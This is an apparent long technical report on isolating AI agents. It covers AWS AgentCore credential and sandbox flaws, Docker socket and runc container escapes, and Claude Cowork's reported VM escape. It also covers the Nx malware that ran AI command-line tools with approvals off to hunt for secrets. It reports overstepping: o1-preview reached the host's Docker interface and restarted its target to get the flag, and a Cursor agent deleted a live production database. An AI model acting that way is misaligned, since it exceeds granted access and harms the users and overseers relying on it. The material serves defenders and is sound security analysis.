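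AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the role. The filter seems inconsistent with that answer, because there is little reason to filter out expected behaviour. AWS published a new page on credentials after the report. Its *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* now warns that "any code or actor running inside the microVM" can get the role's credentials.

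According to the same guidance, customers should give a runtime's role no more privileges than the people and programs that can invoke the runtime have. This is a good rule because a caller who takes the role then gains no new privileges. It is harder to maintain than it sounds, because whoever sets up the role has to know who can invoke the agent, and somebody else may later give more people or programs access.

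Runtime has a similar problem. BeyondTrust found that a single AWS permission lets its holder run commands as root inside a runtime's microVM, next to the agent. These commands bypass the model, so its instructions and safety filters can't stop them. AWS's ready-made "full access" policy for AgentCore includes the permission. An administrator who assigns that policy to let a colleague manage agents also gives the colleague a way to use many of those agents' roles. AWS advises customers to restrict who can run commands and notes that not everyone who can use an agent should be able to.

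### Incomplete isolation and a missing session token

AWS originally described sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external network access". BeyondTrust reported a gap in September 2025, and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team contacted AWS about its own AgentCore research that November. Both teams found that code in sandbox mode could exchange data with an outsider through domain name lookups, which AWS had left on so that programs could find S3.

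AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's first report within three days. It released a fix on 1 November, withdrew it, and said in December that it would change the documentation instead. It rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. In a public statement, AWS said its services were "operating as expected" and recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation.

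BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and Unit 42 published its own on 7 April. AWS closed the gap in mid-April. When Gebala tested sandbox mode on 26 April, lookups of outside names failed, and the code could connect to only one of the AWS services he tried, S3.

So AWS could fix the behaviour it had called expected, though the withdrawn fix suggests that doing so wasn't simple. Gebala found the same kind of gap in VPC mode, the recommended alternative, until he added a filter for domain names, which customers have to set up themselves. According to Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, sandbox mode also still allows access to other organisations' S3 storage, by design. AWS's optional compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter in public or sandbox mode.

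Unit 42 also reported that Runtime's metadata service did not require the session token that AWS had introduced for ordinary machines after the Capital One breach. In *Cracks in the Bedrock*, Hadad (2026) called this a "critical security regression". Agents often fetch web pages or files from addresses that users supply, so without the token requirement, a fairly ordinary request-forgery flaw could have exposed the role's credentials.

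AWS has required the token by default for new agents since 14 February 2026, according to Gebala. Each runtime has its own setting for this requirement, and in March Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* warned that it could still be off. AWS's web console didn't display the setting at the time, so customers had to check each runtime from the command line.

The token would not have stopped the code in Sonrai's tests, because that code was already inside the microVM. Still, AWS had urged customers for more than five years to require the token on their other machines. Of the outside teams' findings, the lack of that requirement in the sandbox is the hardest to blame on customers.

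### Default roles

The danger of an AgentCore role depends on its permissions, which AWS's own software initially set for many customers. The AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program that sets up an agent, can create the runtime, a memory store for conversations, a repository for the agent's container image (the packaged copy of its software) and a role.

In the second part of its research, Unit 42 found that the toolkit's automatic roles covered the whole AWS account and not just the new agent. With such a role, an agent could:

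- read and alter the stored conversations of other agents
- start any other agent in the account
- run code in any of the account's interpreters
- download container images from any repository, including those of unrelated projects

Unit 42 named this "Agent God Mode". The name is a little strong, since the permissions Unit 42 lists don't make the agent an administrator of the account, but they do give one compromised agent a route to every other agent. Interpreters have their own roles, so an agent could gain further permissions by sending code to an interpreter with a more powerful role.

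The role could read another agent's conversations as long as the request included the ID of that agent's memory store. As with Tymshare's billing file, a person only had to learn the name. Unit 42 found such an ID in a container image that the role was allowed to download.

According to BeyondTrust, the toolkit's documented default role had even wider access. It could read all S3 storage in the account and every secret in AWS's secret store, and it had full access to DynamoDB, an AWS database. Other open-source examples for the interpreter used the same role. BeyondTrust also pointed out that AgentCore's services accept roles made for one another. Gateway, which connects agents to outside tools, may need to read secrets, but an interpreter almost never does. If a developer reuses the gateway's role for an interpreter, the interpreter still works, but untrusted code can then read the secrets.

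AWS agreed with much of this. It told Unit 42 that the generated roles had a "flat permission structure" that did not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to the documentation. That seems to have been the main change, since AWS's guidance still describes the policies its command-line tool creates as broad and suitable only for development and testing.

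Unit 42 demonstrated the attack on agents it had set up and assumed that an attacker had already taken over one of them. Neither Unit 42 nor BeyondTrust reported an attack on a real customer through these roles. But the permissions are documented, and AWS has confirmed that they are too broad.

### A package name as the way in

BeyondTrust next found a way for an outsider to get code into the interpreter. AWS publishes a software kit for AgentCore with a function that installs Python packages in an interpreter session. The function put the package's name into a command that it sent to the interpreter's shell. Sergio Garcia, a BeyondTrust researcher, found that a specially written name could make the shell run extra commands. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that these commands could read the interpreter's credentials if it had a role.

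AWS needed two attempts to fix the function. The function originally blocked a short, incomplete list of dangerous characters. In April 2026, AWS switched to checking that the name had the right form, but part of the check was too loose and Garcia got past it. The July version has a stricter check and also marks the name as plain text, so the shell doesn't interpret any of it as a command. AWS published the two flaws as *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) and *CVE-2026-16796* (2026).

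In many agents, the model already writes whatever code the interpreter runs, so an outsider who can steer the model doesn't need a trick with package names. The flaw adds more risk where developers fixed the code in advance and let a user or model choose only the packages, a small choice that they would have had good reason to consider safe.

For customers who couldn't upgrade, AWS advised against passing "untrusted or model-generated input" to the function. The advice is sound, but it rules out letting an agent pick its own packages, an obvious reason to include the function in an agent kit.

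Smith quotes an industry analyst, Mitch Ashley, who said that "the sandbox held as it is designed to do". That is true of the microVM, which contained the commands and kept them from reaching other customers. But the role's credentials were also inside the microVM, and it does not limit how someone can use them elsewhere.

### Who chose the settings

AWS answers most of these reports by citing shared responsibility. AWS secures the microVM, the network infrastructure and the underlying operating system. The customer is responsible for the agent's code, the role's permissions, the commands run in a session and protection against prompt injection.

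The argument is strongest for the code interpreter's role. BeyondTrust acknowledges that an interpreter without a role has no credentials to expose, and creating interpreters without one is among its main recommendations. Only the customer knows which data an agent needs. A narrow role would also have limited the damage from Sonrai's finding and from the package flaws, regardless of AWS's own mistakes.

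It is weaker elsewhere, because several of the relevant choices were AWS's.

| Setting | What AWS supplied | What the customer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Role on a custom code interpreter | Optional | Leave it off or make it narrow |
| Role on Runtime and Harness | Mandatory, and account-wide if the starter toolkit created it | Make it narrow, but not remove it |
| Which code in the microVM can get the role's credentials | All of it | Nothing, short of moving the work elsewhere |
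| Session token for Runtime's metadata service | Not required at first, then the default for new agents from February 2026 | Require it, once AWS offered the setting |
| Domain-name lookups in sandbox mode | Open until April 2026 | Switch to VPC mode and add a filter |
| Audit log of interpreter runs | Off | Turn it on |

The third row matters most for an agent. A customer can choose how much authority the role has, but AWS decided that every program in the microVM gets all of it. Sonrai suggests moving predictable work out of the sandbox. The developer writes a fixed function that does one job in AWS, and the agent calls it through Gateway. The agent can then request only that job, which is fairly close to giving it a capability. AWS sells all the parts for this, but a customer who follows the starter toolkit's automatic setup gets a role inside the microVM instead.

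Customers also relied on AWS's description of sandbox mode, which said it provided complete isolation, so they could reasonably conclude that a broad role was safe there. AWS later changed the wording to "limited external network access", but customers had already created interpreters under the old description.

A warning is less effective than a narrower default role would be, because the toolkit's role continues to work in production and nothing prompts developers to replace it. AWS presumably made the role broad because one that started too narrow might drive some new users away. But the toolkit itself creates the agent's memory store and image repository, so it should be able to limit the role to those resources without asking the developer anything.

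AWS is right that customers have to decide what their agents may do, but it was a mistake to give them a default that AWS itself would not recommend for production systems. Defaults may matter even more in future because, if a feature called role manager is on in a customer's account, AWS automatically attaches a role to each new runtime, and the customer has to choose "Customize" to use a different one.

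In November 2026, AWS added policies that limit access to AgentCore resources across a whole organisation, according to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A security team can now use one policy to stop outsiders from invoking any of the company's agents, instead of changing each agent separately. The team still has to write the policy, and the policy doesn't change which code inside a microVM can read the role's credentials.

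### Google's managed agents

Google's comparable service has different defaults. Its managed agents run commands in a Linux sandbox with no outside network access until the customer lists the permitted domains. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* states that the sandbox "contains no ambient credentials" and can't access other files in the customer's project.

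If a customer attaches a storage folder, Google does put a credential in the sandbox, but this token works only for the folders named in the agent's configuration. Hostile code might misuse the token, but it would reach only data the customer had deliberately given the agent. The agent's access is therefore much closer to what somebody meant to grant.

AWS's best argument for putting a role in the sandbox is that customers want agents to work with stored files. Google meets the same need without a general identity by giving agents access to specific folders. This is less flexible than AWS's approach, which lets code in an AgentCore interpreter use any S3 operation its role allows.

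Google's design also has a weakness. By default it keeps a sandbox's files for seven days after the last use, and agents that receive the same environment ID share them, so a secret that one task leaves in a file could be available to the next. AWS destroys the microVM after each session, which is safer, at least when the customer hasn't added persistent storage. Several outside teams have tested AgentCore, whereas the description of Google's product comes from Google, so some of the apparent difference between the two may come from the extra scrutiny of AgentCore.

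### Request forgery in hosted assistants

A hosted assistant can expose its supplier's identity as well as a customer's. ChatGPT users can build custom versions with "actions", which send requests to a web address the builder provides. In November 2025, the security engineer Jacob Krut described using this feature to make OpenAI's servers, which were running on Microsoft's Azure cloud, send requests to Azure's metadata service. He obtained an access token for the identity attached to the servers. Azure requires a header on such requests, but the feature also let builders set headers, which is the known weakness of that protection. OpenAI fixed the flaw after he reported it.

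In 2024, the security company Tenable had found a similar problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building assistants. Its researchers reached the metadata service and used credentials from it to get into an internal Microsoft database. Microsoft fixed that flaw too.

Both features existed to send requests on a user's behalf, so neither company could block requests altogether. They had to keep requests from reaching internal addresses, and both initially missed a way to reach them. The exposed identity was the supplier's own, so neither company could tell customers to choose a narrower role. With AgentCore, the identity at risk is the customer's, so AWS can leave the choice of role to the customer.

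## Mounted Docker sockets, container escapes and OpenAI's o1 test

In September 2024, OpenAI published safety tests of o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes one challenge in which the model was supposed to attack software in a separate container over a network, but a bug in the test system kept that container from starting.

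The model, an early version without the final safety training, couldn't connect to its target, so it searched the test network for it. It instead found the interface of the Docker service on the virtual machine hosting the test. It used this interface to list the machine's containers, identified the broken one and briefly tried to work out why it had failed. It then started a modified copy of the container and read the flag from the copy's output.

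OpenAI blamed a misconfigured container network, which had let the model reach the Docker interface. The model sent ordinary requests to a service that accepted them, so it needed little hacking skill and didn't break out of anything. OpenAI rated o1-preview's cybersecurity risk as low. The released model, which performed about as well as the early version, solved roughly 7% of professional-level challenges and none of the college-level ones, with 12 attempts at each.

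OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model, but also said it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and access. When the model's goal proved impossible, it acquired access to the host and used that to reach the goal another way. Both descriptions seem fair. The task was to break into something, and OpenAI reports no instruction that put the host off limits, though human competitions of this kind normally forbid attacks on the organisers' own systems.

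No harm followed. OpenAI said its test infrastructure did not depend on the container or the virtual machine for security and remained secure despite the misconfiguration. Many companies that run agents have no other barrier outside the virtual machine.

### Why the Docker socket amounts to control of the host

When somebody types a Docker command, a small program sends the request through the control socket to a background service, which carries it out. The service runs as root unless the owner has chosen a more limited "rootless" mode.

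A caller can ask the service for a container that shares a folder with the host. Docker doesn't limit which folder the caller picks or what the container may do with it. If the caller picks the host's entire disk, a program in the new container can change any file on it. Docker documents this feature and points out that virtual machine software allows similar sharing. Anyone who can use the socket can therefore take control of the machine without exploiting a flaw.

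Docker's service takes the name of a folder and opens it as root, without checking whether the caller could have opened that folder directly. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness. The main safeguard is restricting who can connect to the service.

On Linux, that usually means root and the members of the "docker" group. Tenable's security check *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon* warns that membership is enough to gain elevated privileges. Developers often join the group so they can use Docker without typing an administrator's password. An agent running under such an account can effectively become root on the developer's machine, even if nobody has mounted a socket.

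Owners can also expose the interface over a network. Docker warns that containers on the same machine may still be able to reach it even if a firewall blocks other machines, which is close to what happened in OpenAI's test. Docker now tells owners to protect network access to the interface with encryption and certificates, and its service will not start if they expose the interface over unencrypted HTTP.

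People mount the socket so that a job running in a container can package an application as a container image or start a test database in a container of its own. Mounting it takes one line of configuration and lets the job reuse images that the host has already downloaded. Monitoring tools use the socket to list running containers. By default, Docker doesn't distinguish between callers who may list containers and callers who may start them, so a tool that only needs to read a list gets control of the host. The owner can put a filter in front of the socket that passes only listing requests, which is fairly close to giving the tool a capability.

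Coding agents need Docker for the same reasons build jobs do. In July 2026, Pillar Security's *One Docker socket to rule them all* described how code could escape the sandboxes of three coding agents, Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI, through a Docker socket on the developer's machine. One maker paid for the report but declined to enter the problem in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, arguing that its sandbox denies access to sockets unless the user's settings explicitly allow one. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explains the risk.

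The makers have a point, since a sandbox can't protect a machine from a service that the user has told it to allow. But a developer who allows Docker in order to run tests probably doesn't realize that she is also permitting changes to her whole disk. Pillar Security recommends judging sandboxes by "the daemons they can reach" (background services) as well as by the operations they block. A warning when the user allows the socket would help more than documentation.

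### Privileged containers and shared folders

Linux divides root's power into a few dozen separate permissions called "capabilities". They aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense because they don't name a particular resource. Docker gives a container only a short list of them by default, so root inside a container is much weaker than root on the host and can't, for instance, load new code into the kernel.

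A privileged container gets the full list, along with access to the host's devices, including its disks. It hardly isolates anything, so a program with root inside it can reach the host's files without exploiting a flaw. Some software has a good reason to run this way, such as tools that manage a machine's network or storage. Teams also use privileged containers to run a second Docker service inside a container without mounting the host's socket, but this often gives the container control over the host in a different way. It is also tempting to use the setting to fix a "permission denied" error, because the error disappears and nothing else seems to change. Privileged pods (pods are groups of containers in Kubernetes) also played a part in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

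Shared folders are harder to avoid, since an agent has to read a project to fix it. The danger depends mostly on which folder the developer shares. If she shares her whole home folder, the container also gets access to her cached logins. Write access adds a second problem, because some of the files later run on the host. If an agent changes a build script inside the container and the developer then runs it outside, the script has all her authority.

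Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes finer folder permissions in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. A user can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders staff may share.

### Flaws in runc

Code can also get out of a container without being given a way out. This is called a container escape, and it requires a defect in the software that creates the container or in the underlying kernel.

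The software is usually runc, the program that Docker and Kubernetes use by default to create containers on Linux. In February 2019, its maintainers fixed a flaw that let a hostile container take over the host as root (CVE-2019-5736). In January 2024, they fixed another that exposed the host's files to a container (CVE-2024-21626). Both flaws were rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity, and the remedy for both was a new version of runc.

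In November 2025, Aleksa Sarai, a software engineer at SUSE, announced three more flaws and warned that each could lead to a complete escape. Sarai's *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025) explains that an attacker has to influence how a container starts, for example through a malicious image or Dockerfile, the text file of instructions from which Docker builds an image. In *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, lists services that let customers define their own containers among the systems most at risk. In a Kubernetes cluster, one escape could give an attacker control of everything else on the same machine and possibly the whole cluster. Companies that run only images they have checked face much less danger.

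A coding agent probably belongs in the first group, because it routinely builds unfamiliar projects from their Dockerfiles. If it uses the host's own Docker service to build them, a flaw in runc puts the host at risk.

All three flaws have a severity of 7.3. Sarai cautioned that this score is for runc alone and that the same flaws would probably score much higher in Docker or Kubernetes. The maintainers told vendors about them on 16 October and released versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 on 5 November, with more than 20 patches. They suggested that people who couldn't update at once run programs in the container without root, or use a user namespace, which makes root in the container an account with no special power on the host. Docker has supported user namespaces for years but doesn't turn them on by default.

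Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) describes one of the three flaws as an incomplete fix for a flaw from 2019 (not the takeover flaw above). Sarai said the maintainers had known such an attack was possible, and had even discussed it at conferences, but were still working on a better fix when other researchers reported it. He also found similar flaws in two rival programs, youki and crun. The developers of LXC, an older container system, don't treat such escapes as security bugs, because they consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure. Sarai called their policy understandable.

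Fixing runc doesn't help if the flaw is in the kernel, which every container on a machine shares. In May 2026, Docker published advice on "Copy Fail", a Linux kernel flaw, for people running containers on machines that didn't yet have the kernel fix.

### The Docker Desktop flaw

Many developers use Docker Desktop to run Docker on Windows and Mac computers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9074* (2025) describes a flaw that Docker disclosed in August 2025, which let any Linux container on the computer reach the Docker service's interface over an internal network without authenticating. A container could then start and control other containers. In some setups, including one common on Windows, it could also mount the computer's drive with the privileges of the person running Docker Desktop. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 and affected every version from 4.25 until Docker fixed it in 4.44.3.

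The exposed interface was the same kind that o1-preview had found a year earlier, and it gave a container much the same power as a mounted socket. But the computer's owner hadn't granted that power or misconfigured anything. In an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Docker acknowledged that a hostile container could use the interface "without requiring the Docker socket to be mounted". Enhanced Container Isolation, an optional protection in Docker Desktop, didn't prevent this, and neither did leaving the network interface switched off in the settings. Even developers who had kept the socket out of every container had to install the update.

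### An agent that left its virtual machine

Agents can also escape virtual machines, which should be harder to escape than containers because they have their own kernels. In July 2026, security researchers at Accomplish AI reported that Claude Cowork had escaped the Linux virtual machine where it could run code on a user's Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, the researchers connected one folder and sent a short message, and the agent then read and wrote files across the Mac without any request for permission. It could reach cloud credentials and keys to remote machines. The researchers estimated that the problem affected about 500,000 people.

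The agent first became root inside the virtual machine by exploiting a Linux kernel flaw with a severity of nearly eight out of ten. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that the kernel's developers fixed the flaw in mid-June, before Accomplish AI disclosed its findings on 23 July. So the flaw was already public, and an updated kernel in the virtual machine would probably have blocked this route. The article calls the flaw a zero-day, but that term normally means a flaw the software's developers don't yet know about.

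Besides the kernel flaw, the escape also required a connection between the virtual machine and the host, because root inside a virtual machine has no power over the host without one. In Cowork, this was a writable shared folder containing the Mac's whole filesystem. Cowork's designers reserved the folder for root inside the virtual machine, assuming the agent would never become root.

In May, Anthropic had written that Cowork's virtual machine could access the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". If Accomplish AI's account is right, this was true only for ordinary accounts inside the virtual machine. Anthropic had also explained that only two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent became root, and the limit on folders was evidently not one of the two.

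The Next Web reported that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a specific fix. The next version of Cowork runs code in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem. People who choose to run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten the settings, for instance by restricting which files the Mac shares. A more reliable fix would be for the Mac to share only the chosen folder, because root access inside the virtual machine would then expose none of the Mac's other files.

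Docker had similar trouble in 2026 with Docker Sandboxes, a product that gives each coding agent its own microVM. In August, *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, recorded that code in a sandbox could write to a host folder that the user had attached as read-only (severity 5.7). stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists two flaws that are more severe. One was in folder sharing on Macs (9.4). The other, in the relay that connects a sandbox to sockets on the host, let a hostile sandbox reach sockets outside the shared folder (8.7).

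All these flaws were in connections that someone had opened on purpose. A virtual machine that shared nothing with its host would have avoided them, but it would be of little use to an agent that has to work on the user's files. Each connection needs its own software to enforce its limits, and that software is usually much newer than the virtual machine's. Anthropic wrote that in its own products, the established isolation software had been dependable and the part that failed was a network filter it had built itself.

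### Grants and defects

A mounted Docker socket can do as much damage as a container escape, but the two need different remedies because somebody granted the socket's authority, while an escape exploits a defect.

Updating Docker doesn't remove a mounted socket, because the service is working as intended. The owner has to find the mount in the configuration and delete it or replace it with something that grants less access. They can do this at any time without waiting for a vendor, and an automatic check can search for the mount. A container escape doesn't appear in any configuration. The owner has to wait for a fix and install it, and until then the only protection is another barrier behind the one that failed.

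Confusing access granted through a mount with flaws in the container software leads to wasted effort. If a company moves its agent from a container to a microVM but still connects it to the host's Docker socket, the separate kernel adds almost no protection. If the company reviews every mount but runs an old version of runc, an attacker can still use a malicious Dockerfile to escape the container.

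If an agent inherits a Docker socket that a platform team deliberately mounted for a build job, the socket is still part of the agent's unintended authority, because the team did not mean to grant it to the agent. The exposed interface in OpenAI's test was a similar but less deliberate case, since it came from a configuration that OpenAI could change to remove it.

Simply forbidding the socket tends to fail because the agent still needs to build and run containers. Docker Sandboxes instead puts a private Docker service inside each microVM, as daily.dev's *Why MicroVMs* explains. The agent can use all the usual Docker features, but it controls only its own service, not the host's. Despite the flaws above, this seems like the right approach because it removes the reason for mounting the socket. The drawback is that the agent can't use images already stored on the host and has to download its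 own.

Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* summarises Docker's advice on choosing between containers and microVMs. Containers are enough for software that doesn't need access to the host's Docker service. A microVM is better for autonomous software that needs many of Docker's features but that the owner wouldn't trust with the host.

### What each layer isolates

A container relies on two features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the system, so it can't see other processes or use their network connections. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the group can use, which leaves enough for other programs but doesn't prevent data theft. Programs in the container still send their requests, such as a request to open a file, to the host's kernel.

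gVisor, which Google developed, puts another program in between. It is a user-space kernel, meaning an ordinary program that does much of a kernel's work. It answers most requests from the sandboxed code itself and passes relatively few to the host, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to get through gVisor and another to get through the host's kernel. The price is that some programs run more slowly and a few don't work. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers when Claude runs code for users of its chat website, and each session starts with fresh files.

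With a microVM, the host offers the inner kernel only a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card.

| Layer | What handles the code's requests | What an escape usually requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | A flaw in the host's kernel or in software such as runc | Very little |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A separate program that passes few requests to the host | A flaw in that program, then another in the host | Slower or incompatible programs |
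| MicroVM | Its own kernel | A flaw in the virtual machine software or in the host's support for it | Memory, start-up time and harder monitoring |

Anthropic ran into the drawbacks in the last row with Cowork, which uses a full virtual machine. Companies' security software couldn't monitor what was happening inside it. The agent program also ran inside at first, so if the machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent program out, and now only the code that the agent executes runs inside the machine.

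These layers are in rough order of strength, but even the strongest gives no guarantee. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, concluded from tests of an OpenAI security model that people can no longer assume an ordinary virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reported that Firecracker, the microVM software that AWS uses, provided some containment in the tests, and argued for fast updates and virtual machines that expose as little as possible. These findings make OpenAI's 2024 decision not to rely on either the container or the virtual machine around its tests look wiser.

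### Credentials inside the sandbox

None of these layers protects a credential stored inside it, as the findings about Amazon's AgentCore showed. A program can read an environment variable in a microVM as easily as in a container, and a cloud key works on the provider's servers, which the host's kernel doesn't control.

Strong isolation may even make this worse if it persuades people that they can safely put more inside the sandbox. Anthropic draws the better conclusion that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox if it was never put there. Cowork therefore keeps its credentials in the Mac's keychain, the system's encrypted password store, and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session.

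But keeping credentials on the host works only if code in the sandbox can't reach the host or get the credentials sent back. The agent in Accomplish AI's demonstration could read other keys that users had left in ordinary files on the Mac. Docker Sandboxes also keeps some credentials on the host, but according to stack.watch, it had a flaw. When a user logged in to an outside service through the sandbox, Docker's software could return the real access tokens to the sandbox instead of hiding them.

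## The Nx package attack of 2025 and the credentials on a developer's machine

A developer's laptop holds logins for most of the systems she works on, and any program she runs there can usually use them. In August 2025, an attacker exploited this through Nx, a free tool for building and testing large software projects that was installed about six million times a week. Installing a malicious version of Nx started a program that collected credentials from the machine and published them on the internet. The program used the developer's own AI tools for part of the search.

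### How the bad versions got out

JavaScript developers share packages of code through a public registry called npm. The Nx team published its packages with an npm token stored as a secret for an automated publishing job on GitHub. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, reproduces the team's advisory on how an outsider got the token.

On 21 August, the Nx team added a job that checked the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the project. A flaw let a specially written title run as a command. Someone pointed this out publicly that evening, and the team removed the job from the main branch the next day. But an outdated branch still had a copy, and the attacker used that copy on 24 August.

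The title check had no access to the npm token, so the team didn't see at first how the flaw could expose a secret. But GitHub gave the check its own token, which could write to the Nx repository. The attacker used that token to start the publishing job with altered code that sent the npm token to an outside address.

Checking a title doesn't require write access. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's later account for the team, explains that the repository still had GitHub's original setting, which gave such jobs read and write access. GitHub switched to read-only access for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't change existing ones. AWS's safer metadata service spread slowly for the same reason.

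The first malicious versions appeared at 6:32 p.m. US Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported the problem on GitHub two hours later, but nobody on the Nx team noticed until almost 10 p.m. npm removed most of the malicious versions at 10:44 p.m., a little over four hours after the first appeared, and removed two related packages the next morning.

Some victims had never chosen to install Nx on the affected machine. The Nx team's extension for the code editor VS Code installed the latest Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor during those four hours could be enough to run the malware. The advisory lists AI agents among the other programs that may install a package without anyone asking.

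### What the malware took

The malicious code ran automatically during installation, as an ordinary program under the developer's user account. According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, it copied environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm. It then looked for GitHub's command-line tool, which was already logged in on many machines, and used it to create a public repository in the developer's GitHub account. It uploaded the stolen data there in an encoding that anyone could undo.

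The attacker stole the saved GitHub login and also used it to send out the stolen data. This meant the attacker didn't need a server of their own, and a connection to GitHub from a developer's machine looks normal. A rule limiting which outside addresses the machine could reach would hardly have helped, because most developers have to allow GitHub.

On 28 August, the attacker began using stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. One organisation had more than 700 exposed. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked secrets, found 82,901 secrets in the repositories exposed in this second wave, and 11,168 of them still worked. A developer typically saves a GitHub login so that she can upload code, but the attacker could use the same login to publish her employer's private code.

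The two companies' counts differ, partly because they worked from different samples.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | More than 2,000 secrets; more than 1,700 users affected | 2,349 secrets in 1,079 repositories |
| Victims with an AI command-line tool | About half | 33% |
| Success of the AI searches | Under a quarter led to leaked data | 95 of 366 machines produced the requested list |
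| Private repositories exposed in the second wave | More than 6,700 | 10,767 |

GitHub took down the first wave of repositories fairly quickly, but more than 24 hours later, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens in Wiz's data were still valid. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority hadn't known the attack affected them. The evidence was often in employees' personal GitHub accounts, where company security teams couldn't see it.

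### The search by AI tools

StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems, called this the first known case of malware using AI command-line tools on developers' machines. The malware looked for three tools (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q), and when it found one, it ran that tool with the usual approval prompts turned off. It told the tools to write a list of files that might be worth stealing, then tried to upload those files itself.

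The AI tools didn't give the malware access to more files, since it already ran under the developer's account. Wiz suggests that the attacker used them for flexibility and because security software might not recognise the method. The malware depended on a saved login to the AI company's service, so the search was billed to the developer's own account. Some searches failed because of problems with credit or credentials.

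Others failed because the model refused. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because by default it could work only in the current project's folder. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

GitGuardian suggested the refusals might be an "unintentional but valuable security control". They helped, but Gemini's folder limit seems a better example for defenders to follow. The attacker rewrote the instructions several times that evening, and the wording affected how often the models refused. The folder limit didn't depend on how the model interpreted the request, though it was only as strong as the software that enforced it.

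The AI searches caused little of the damage, although they got most of the headlines. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files the searches led to, compared with more than 2,000 in the first wave as a whole. Nearly all the others came from copying environment variables and saved tokens, which would have worked just as well ten years earlier. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a similar search now would probably find more secrets whenever the model agreed to carry it out.

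The Nx team replaced its npm token with trusted publishing, in which npm checks that a release comes from the project's own publishing job. A team member must also approve each release with a second proof of identity. This is better than hiding the old token more carefully, because there is no longer a long-lived token to steal. But it protects only the Nx packages. For everyone else, Strumpflohner recommends avoiding plain-text tokens and regularly checking what a machine has stored.

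### Why the keys are there

Both channels the malware used are far older than AI agents. Unix has passed environment variables from one program to the next since the late 1970s. The early variables were harmless settings, such as the terminal type and the folders to search for programs. Every new program received a copy, so a user could set them once and all her tools would work.

Developers later began putting secrets in environment variables, when they started running the same code on many rented servers that each needed its own passwords. This was safer than writing the passwords into the source code, but every program still received the variables by default, as it had before they held anything sensitive.

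An environment variable doesn't include any record of who set it or why. A program can pass fewer variables to the programs it starts, but few do, because leaving one out may break something. Deleting a variable later doesn't remove it from programs already running, because each has its own copy.

Logins ended up in the home folder because early Unix machines had many users, and each had a folder that file permissions could make private. By the 1980s, some network tools could read a user's remote passwords from a file there, so the user didn't have to type them each time. The designers were mainly worried about other people on the same machine, so the permissions give little protection on a laptop with one user.

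A developer normally starts a coding agent from a terminal, so the agent inherits access through both channels. The shell has already loaded her environment variables, and the agent runs under her account. Docker writes in a series on agent failures that "nothing sits between the model's decision and the shell's execution".

A secret in an environment variable can spread without an attacker. According to the documentation for Bernstein, software for running coding agents, a variable may end up in the model's conversation, in requests its tools send, or in logs and error messages. Secrets in environment variables also leaked at Hugging Face in July 2026, as a later section describes.

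In another GitGuardian analysis of compromised machines, reported by SC Media, about 30% held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than 100. Agents add more secrets to a machine because they need keys for the services they connect to. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model outside tools, and GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets exposed in MCP configuration files.

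### The token that an agent found

PocketOS, a small American company, makes booking software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers depended on. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of the details come from a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, confirmed the central facts in a post by one of its engineers (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

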